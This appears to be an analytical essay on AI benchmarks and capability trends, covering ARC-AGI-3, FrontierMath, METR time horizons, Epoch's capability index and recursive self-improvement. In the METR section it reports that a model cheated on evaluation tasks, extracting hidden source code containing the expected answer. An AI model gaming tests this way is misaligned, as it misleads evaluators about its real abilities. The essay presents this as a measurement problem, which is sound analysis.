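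Each level that a player completes earns

(h / a)²,

capped slightly above 100%, where a is the number of actions the player took and h is the number a middling human tester took. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. In practice ARC Prize stops a model that uses more than five times the human number. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A player can't reach a level without finishing the one before, so most of the points depend on a series of successes.

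The table gives results on the semi-private set, 55 unpublished games that ARC Prize sends to AI companies' servers during tests. The results come from the paper, from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and, for GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, makes the Claude models. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts.

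| Date (2026) | Model | Effort | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | max | standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | high | standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | high | standard | 54.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | max | standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | high | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The record on the standard harness (the software that connects the model to the game) rose by about 30 points between March and July, and by another 33 between July and September. These look like two equal jumps, but the scoring rule makes them hard to compare. Suppose a model has the same chance q of completing each level it reaches, and plays as efficiently as the human tester when it does. Its expected score on a five-level game is

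(q + 2q² + 3q³ + 4q⁴ + 5q⁵) / 15.

Scores of 0.5%, 30% and 63% then correspond to q values of about 7%, 70% and 88%. By this estimate, the rise from 0.5% to 30% was a much larger improvement than the rise from 30% to 63%. The figures are only a rough guide, because real levels differ in difficulty and the models don't always play efficiently. But ARC Prize found that once the best models have worked out a game's rules, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do, which is close to what the calculation assumes.

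Between March and July, ARC Prize changed the instructions it gave to models. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize now explicitly invited models to carry notes from one turn to the next, and it didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. The rise from 0.50% to 30.16% is therefore not a strict like-for-like comparison. But the new instructions probably explain little of the rise, since Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% with them.

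The scoring rule also changed in April. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that the human baseline became the median tester on each level instead of the second-best tester, which makes a high score easier to get. This doesn't affect the comparison much either, because the 0.50% comes from the paper's revised edition, which uses the new rule.

The March figure was also a record for general-purpose models only. A small neural network built for these games scored 12.58% in a 2025 preview contest by learning which actions changed the image. That contest used only three hidden games, so its scores aren't comparable with the later ones.

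Besides the model, the main difference between the July and September results was the effort setting. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort, where Astra scored 54.8%. Comparing the two at high effort would reduce the gain from 33 points to 25, although each company defines "high" for itself. The budget wasn't fixed either. ARC Prize's policy limits each run to $10,000, but Astra's 62.7% run cost $26,098.

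Each score also comes from a single run, according to the policy. Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with reasoning turned off, the reverse of what one would expect. Some of that difference may be luck, but nobody can tell how much without repeated runs. A gain of 25 or 33 points is probably too large to be luck alone, but differences of a few points between models are weak evidence that one is better.

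### Two scores on the same day

ARC Prize tested the same model with two harnesses and published both results together, so the rise from 62.7% to 99.9% wasn't progress over time.

The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model has to write down anything it will need later. When OpenAI studied the effects of this in July, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew beyond 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and the software summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

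OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize later found an even bigger effect on its own hidden games. Its Provider Adapter harness gave Astra the same two features, and Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than its best result on the standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at $18,817. Astra's main difficulty on the standard harness seems to have been keeping track of what it had already worked out, much as the main difficulty for the system in the 50-step example was catching mistakes.

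ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things. The standard one compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the other measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed. Either works for judging progress, as long as both models use the same one. News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. TNW, a technology news site, acknowledged making this mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

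It is less clear whether the standard harness treats all companies equally. The Decoder, another news site, describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of connection that lacked features available for Claude. If so, Sol's 7.8% was too low, and some of the apparent progress from Sol to Astra could be because the missing features lowered Astra's score less.

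Some harnesses add human knowledge of the task as well as memory. Before the launch, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game and zero on another. Without it, the model scored zero on both. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. A model from July could therefore do far better than its official score, but the engineers deserve some of the credit unless the harness works equally well on unfamiliar games.

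Comparisons with people need care too. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Astra, on the Provider Adapter at max effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a step change, but said it was not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

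The jump also did not appear on every benchmark. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same score as the model it replaced. A score can rise suddenly on one benchmark because a new model has overcome a particular obstacle, which other tests may not contain.

### Tasks the model has seen before

*Brain in a Vat* points out that developers train language models on so much of the internet that the training data may include the test questions. A model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but a company can still train a model on thousands of similar tasks.

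ARC Prize believes models have been trained on material from its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which use puzzles with coloured grids. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it represented the colours as numbers without mentioning the code in the instructions. The model's reasoning still correctly described 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Such training needn't be deliberate, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that a model can handle something new. By July 2026, Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first benchmark and 90.4% on the second.

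For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones, and it checks the gap between a model's scores on the two sets for signs of a leak. A suspicious gap is hard to recognise, however, because it is unclear what gap to expect without a leak. The foundation's paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while its later testing policy describes them as harder. Sol's scores (13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones) fit the paper's description.

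SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, had both this problem and faulty marking. Models have to fix real bugs in open-source software, and automatic tests check each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark. The tests rejected some correct solutions in at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

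A model that always wrote a correct fix could therefore lose up to about 16 points, while a model that had memorized the original programmer's fix would pass. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a rise at the top of the scale might come from better memory rather than better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and Epoch AI has since rated it flawed.

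### Corrected questions and full marks

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for Astra.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected edition, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors in an answer key lower the scores of strong systems most. If a fifth of the official answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would score 80%, then gain 20 points when the key was corrected. A system that could solve 5% of the problems would gain only about one point. Corrections like these could explain part of a rise from 5% to 98%, but not all of it.

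Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems. It later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The next model can't score noticeably higher, however good it is, so a chart of record scores will flatten when the systems are at their strongest.

ARC-AGI-3 has reached the same point on one of its harnesses. In November 2026, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer OpenAI model had scored 100%. That would be a gain over the first Astra of 0.1 points on the Provider Adapter, or 37 points on the standard harness.

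Even published scores for the same model can change. TNW reports that OpenAI altered five scores on Astra's launch page after publishing it. The FrontierMath score for a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, harness and run.

### Checks for a reported jump

Before treating a jump in a score as a jump in ability, a reader should check five things:

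- **The tasks should be the same.** A corrected edition often keeps the old name. If the new score comes from a new edition, the older model needs a score on that edition too.
- **The harness should be the same.** If a company reports a score from its own software, the useful comparison is with the previous model on that software, even if the previous model's official score is better known.
- **The budget should be the same.** This includes reasoning effort, money, the number of actions and the number of attempts. A company that reports the best of several runs will show a gain even if the model hasn't changed.
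- **The tasks should be new to the model.** Secret questions are better than public ones, but they offer less protection if a developer can produce thousands of close imitations. Good results on a quite different test of the same skill are more convincing.
- **The improvement should also appear on a measure without a threshold.** For a long task, this could be the share of steps a system gets right, and for a game, the number of levels it completes. If that measure has risen steadily, the jump probably comes from the scoring rule. Indices that combine many benchmarks also help, because different tests reach their steep stretches at different times.

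## Measures of general capability: task length and combined indices

Leading models can saturate a benchmark within months, so researchers need other scales to track progress over several years. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses the length of the tasks a system can complete. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one index. The best models have improved faster on both scales since 2024, but people disagree about how much faster and about what the scales measure.

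### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring AI systems by their *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a system completes with a 50% success rate.

METR uses three sets of tasks. HCAST and RE-Bench contain longer programming and research problems, and the third set adds 66 short ones. The tasks take humans between one second and 16 hours. People with the relevant expertise attempt each task, and METR defines its length as the average time of those who succeed. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

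Next, METR fits a curve to each model's results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a person needs for it, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, as if each task were an opponent whose rating rose with the logarithm of its length.

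Suppose a model has h = 4 hours and β = 1. It completes 94% of 15-minute tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also charts the 80% horizon, which for this model is one hour. Real models can have a similar gap between their 50% and 80% horizons. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, had a 50% horizon of roughly 17 hours, according to the website Globaia, and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, according to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

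These figures don't measure how long the model takes, which may be a few minutes. They also don't mean that a model with a four-hour horizon can do half of everything that takes a person four hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that all the tasks involve software engineering or research.

Task length is a sensible measure because, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains, AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the individual steps. It also avoids the sudden jumps described in the previous section. The imaginary system in that section halved its error rate every year, so the number of steps it could complete with 50% success would have roughly doubled each year, from about 3 to 7, 14, 27, 55 and then 111.

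Much of the real growth seems to have come about this way. The published version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al.) attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised estimate, *Time Horizon 1.1*, using more tasks and new testing software.

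| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 to 2025 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 to 2025 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old results in both columns.)

A forecast depends heavily on the starting year. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 13-fold at the first rate and about 300-fold at the last. The most recent data are more relevant to the near future, but there are fewer of them. METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the doubling time since 2024.

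The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Raising the estimates for the newest models and lowering those for old ones makes the trend steeper.

A given increase in the horizon is also easier at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

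The best models crossed most of that easy stretch in 2024. On METR's original tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for a January 2024 version of GPT-4 to 30 minutes for an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the apparent acceleration that year may therefore come from the scale.

The easy stretch can't explain the growth since then. On the revised tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later. Both horizons are above the easy stretch, and the increase amounts to a doubling every 113 days. That is much shorter than seven months, though two estimates with wide error margins can't establish a precise rate.

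### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and by 2026 it was running out of them. The revised set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

For example, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 66 hours. That interval covers 11 to 16 months of progress, depending on the doubling time used. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months could be real or a statistical accident, and quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

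In June, METR (2026) had a worse problem testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
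| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure probably makes the horizon too short, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding these attempts seems fairer, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks.

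METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend. That was a reasonable way to assess one model's danger, but because the judgement relied partly on the trend, it can't also be used as evidence for the trend.

METR released a new set of tasks in November 2026, some much longer than before and some more open-ended. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), relying on press reports, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

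If a work week means 40 hours, progress was faster than at least one well-informed person expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her software forecasts much too conservative. But the new tasks differ from those she had in mind, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

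The results on open-ended tasks were less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What an hour of human work means

The horizon also depends on who METR timed and what they were doing. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler, recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. METR had averaged the times of successful attempts only, and including the failed ones lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. Other plausible errors could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

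The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are all double the true values, every model's horizon is doubled too, but the growth from one model to the next stays the same. The estimates of growth are therefore more reliable than any single horizon.

An error that differs between short and long tasks would still affect the estimated growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it had, its times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for the easier ones, and the horizon would be growing faster than METR estimates.

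Nathan Witkin makes a more basic objection in *Against the METR graph*. He argues that the measure gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, because METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people on tasks unlike real work. A computer can score every task, none requires working with others, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few. METR acknowledges these limits.

The companies' internal figures suggest that he is right about how much this matters, at least for horizon length. In its *Research acceleration* update, OpenAI (2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of two or three hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. At 80% reliability, Naam puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that the horizons expected from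 benchmark scores would be 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Some of this gap comes from differences in expertise. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could count as more than two hours on METR's scale.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. I find this less convincing than his point about the size of the gap. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved. If researchers hand over harder work once easy work goes well, the success rate can stay flat while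 the models get better.

METR has also tried measuring capability in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where people spend very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster. Volunteers had already improved this program 33-fold, so further gains were hard to find, and newer models may do better.

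### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses results from nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. A plain average wouldn't work, because developers test old models on old benchmarks and new models on new ones. The index uses the statistical method of Ho and colleagues, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The expected score is

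1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a sets how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. This is the Elo curve again. A model as capable as a benchmark is difficult scores 50%.

The method can compare models that have no useful test in common, as long as other models link them. Let a = 1 and give an easy benchmark a difficulty of 0. An early model scores 50% on it, so its capability is 0. A second model scores 95% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is about 2.9. It scores 20% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is about 4.3. A third model gets full marks on the easy benchmark, which reveals little about its capability, but it scores 80% on the hard one, so its capability is about 5.7.

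The real calculation fits all the scores at once, then rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. One point has no meaning outside the scale. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Felten and his readers had the same problem with Elo ratings. A straight line on the ECI shows steady progress only if one accepts that each point represents an equal increase in capability.

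### Whether progress sped up in 2024

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI looked for a change in the index's rate of growth. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it selected the 17 that had set a new record. It then fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 dates for the point where the lines met. In the best fit, they met on 8 April 2024.

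| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after it | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Later rate divided by earlier rate | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used standard tests that penalise the extra flexibility. Two lines still did better, though not overwhelmingly. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the 17 points, two lines did better in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on the test. Epoch AI didn't compare them with a smooth curve that steepens continuously, so the result is better evidence that progress sped up than that it did so at a particular moment.

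April 2024 is also earlier than the usual explanation would suggest. Many people credit the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The method may have caused the mismatch. Because the two lines have to meet, a sudden rise in late 2024 would move the bend to an earlier date.

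Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removed that restriction. It examined four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the next six months. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models best described the first three measures, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast.

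Epoch AI found no speedup in progress on WeirdML. This test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

The ECI and METR's horizons show an acceleration of about the same size. Naam's rule of thumb is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The horizon would then double every seven months at 8.3 points a year, which is METR's long-run figure, and about every four months at 15.5 points a year.

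This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears because, as Epoch AI notes, the evidence for acceleration comes mainly from programming and mathematics. The acceleration is probably real for such easily checked work, but there is much less evidence for other kinds of work, and METR's results on judgement suggest that the acceleration may be smaller there.

### How early GPT-6 Astra was

GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025. Epoch AI, in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gave Astra 167 in September 2026. AI Impacts' formula for a discontinuity turns this gain of 17 points in 1.07 years into a number of years ahead of the trend. With the faster rate of about 15 points a year,

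17 / 15 − 1.07 = 0.06 years,

or about three weeks early. With the earlier rate of about 8 points a year,

17 / 8 − 1.07 = 1.05 years.

The same model, with the same score, was either almost exactly on time or a year early.

| Past rate, points a year | Astra's arrival |
|---|---|
| 8 (before April 2024) | about a year early |
| 13 (low end of the later rate) | 12 weeks early |
| 14 (Epoch AI's newer estimate) | 7 weeks early |
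| 15 | 3 weeks early |
| 18 (high end of the later rate) | 7 weeks late |

The newer estimate comes from Epoch AI's page on the trend since September 2024.

Errors in the scores also matter. GPT-5's score is exact because it helps define the scale, but Epoch AI's 90% intervals for other leading models of 2025 extend two to five points on either side. Astra's three-week lead over the rate of 15 points a year is less than one point, so it could easily be due to error. If Astra's true score were three points lower, it would be seven weeks late against that rate, and if it were three points higher, it would be three months early. Against the old rate, the same errors would change its lead to 8 or 17 months, so it would still be clearly ahead.

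The recent rate is the better baseline for judging Astra. By September 2026 the faster trend had lasted about two years, and anyone following the index knew about it. Using the old rate credits Astra with an acceleration that began with earlier models.

The best model of April 2024 scored about 127. Someone who had extended the old trend from that point would have expected a score of 167 in early 2029, so AI was more than two years ahead of that expectation when Astra came out. This lead built up gradually over many releases, whereas AlphaGo gained most of its lead over the trend in Go within two years.

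### Models that companies keep to themselves

Public records include only models that companies let outsiders test. If scores rise 15 points a year and a company holds back its best model for four months, the public record is five points behind. A constant delay makes the public trend late without changing its slope, but if delays are getting longer, the public trend is too flat.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with rare access to unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had estimated about 1.7, the blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Globaia attributes the difference mainly to newer unreleased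 models. Thezvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single step up in spring 2026 and no other change of pace.

The record on the public index has risen at a nearly constant rate, by about 15 points a year from the first reasoning models to GPT-5 and about 16 from GPT-5 to Astra. iXBT reports that OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's 14.

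Anthropic may therefore be an exception. Naam thinks much of its acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies, which can happen without the whole field speeding up. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's report before publication, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains.

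### Hacking tests and business use

Some specialised tests show even faster progress. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on its own hacking tasks, and reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend. Success at hacking is as easy to check as success at programming and mathematics, because a system either gets in or doesn't. The result is good evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous in this area, but it adds little to the case for a general acceleration.

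Businesses have adopted AI much more slowly than its time horizon has grown. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*). A time horizon that doubles every four months would grow fourfold in that time.

The two numbers measure different things, and a share of firms can't keep doubling for long. The survey also counts a firm that uses AI once a week the same as one that has reorganised around it. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence that the models aren't improving, but better evidence that benchmark gains don't quickly change how firms work.

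Trust is one likely reason. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record on METR's scale won't by itself persuade companies to hand work over to AI, and METR's curve suggests why. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 10 hours. If a firm needs 99% reliability, the horizon falls to about 24 minutes.

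## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI laboratories give far more work to AI agents than most firms do, and much of that work goes into building the next model. This is more directly relevant to takeoff than a game result, because AlphaGo did not help build its successors. Self-play made AlphaGo Zero better at Go, but people had designed its network, search and training method, and skill at Go did not help improve them. A model that can do AI research might speed up the development of the next model, which might then speed up the development of the one after it.

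AI speeding up AI research is usually called *recursive self-improvement*. Some writers use the term for any contribution AI makes to its own development, and others only for AI research that no longer needs people.

### When feedback speeds up progress

Suppose a laboratory has just doubled its research capability in 12 months. Its better AI now lets it work s times as fast, but the next doubling needs h times as much work because the easiest improvements are gone. That doubling will therefore take 12 × h/s months. Progress speeds up if s is larger than h and slows down if s is smaller.

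| Doubling | Months if s = 2 and h = 1.5 | Months if s = 2 and h = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9 | 18 |
| Third | 6.8 | 27 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 40.5 |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 60.8 |
| All five | 37 | 158 |

In the middle column, the total never exceeds 48 months, however many doublings there are. Capability would therefore become infinite within four years, which is the strict meaning of *intelligence explosion*. Nothing real becomes infinite, so s would eventually have to fall or h to rise. In the right-hand column, AI doubles the speed of research with each doubling, but progress still slows down. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but this case shows that it would not necessarily do so.

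Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the condition more generally. Their key quantity is an elasticity, ε, the percentage by which the rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency rises when that efficiency rises by 1%, with the number of researchers and chips held fixed. It has two parts:

ε = a + b × c.

Here a is the direct effect of past improvements on finding new ones, b is how much a gain in AI's capability speeds up the search for better algorithms, and c is how much better algorithms raise that capability. Each doubling takes 2^(1−ε) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates by itself only if ε is above 1. In the table, ε is about 1.4 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Without help from AI, only a remains, and a is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors.

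The people and resources that laboratories put into research change over time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that if enough are added, progress can speed up in calendar time even while each further improvement takes more work. Faster progress alone therefore doesn't show that the feedback could sustain itself.

### Limits from compute and experiments

Researchers have to test most ideas about AI by training models, which takes chips and time. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. An AI that produced ten times as many ideas would need far more chips to test them all, or would have to be much better at picking the good ones. Nobody knows how far good judgement can replace experiments, and the one attempt to estimate this was inconclusive. Researchers would also still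 have to wait three months for the results of a three-month training run, even if AI designed it in an hour.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips assigned to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI reports that other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so its researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

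Better algorithms may also be of little use without more training compute. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider a world in which

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing. Real algorithms are probably not this dependent on scale, but the transformer's advantage over older networks did grow with compute.

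AI may also help with only some parts of training. If two processes each use 50 units of compute and AI cuts one of them to 1, the total falls from 100 to 51. Training becomes almost twice as efficient, but the second process then blocks further gains, so this kind of progress would come in a spurt.

Some of these limits could ease, because better AI earns money that pays for chips and data. But factories and data centres take much longer to build than software, so this feedback is slower.

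### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents the company's internal evidence up to May 2026. In September, Anthropic added an index of research automation, and OpenAI published its own figures.

| Measure | Result | Who or what rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: merged code written by Claude | over 80% in May 2026 | automatic attribution |
| Anthropic: lines of code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by spring 2026 | a count |
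| Anthropic: staff output compared with having no AI | 4 times, the median answer in March 2026 | 130 employees, judging themselves |
| Anthropic: success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier | Claude |
| Anthropic: choosing a better next step than a researcher did | 64% in April 2026, up from 51% in November 2025 | Claude |
| Anthropic: research and development work that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Claude |
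| OpenAI: agents' working time per human workday | 3.1 eight-hour days in mid-August 2026 | a count |
| OpenAI: successful 4–8 hour tasks in which a person had to intervene | over half | an AI classifier |

For its index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 narrow categories, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how the company carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude graded AI's part in them on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which counts as "leading", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

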